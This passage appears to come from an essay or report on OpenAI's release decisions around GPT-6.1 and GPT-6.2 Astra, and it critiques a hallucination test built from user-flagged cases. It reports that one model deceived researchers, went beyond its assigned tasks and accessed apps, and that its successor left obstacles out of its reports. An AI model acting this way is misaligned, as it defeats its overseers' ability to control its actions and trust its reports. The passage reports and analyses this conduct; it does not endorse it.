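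OpenAI's release decisions give some idea of its priorities. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authority and one of reporting its actions. Deception was therefore only part of the reason for the cancellation. Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, despite its high guessing rate and its greater tendency to leave obstacles out of its reports.

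The chapter on hallucinations in the GPT-6 Astra card lists one test, which uses cases that users had flagged. These cases are useful because they come from real conversations, but users can flag only what they notice. A test built from them will therefore tend to miss invented references that nobody looked up.
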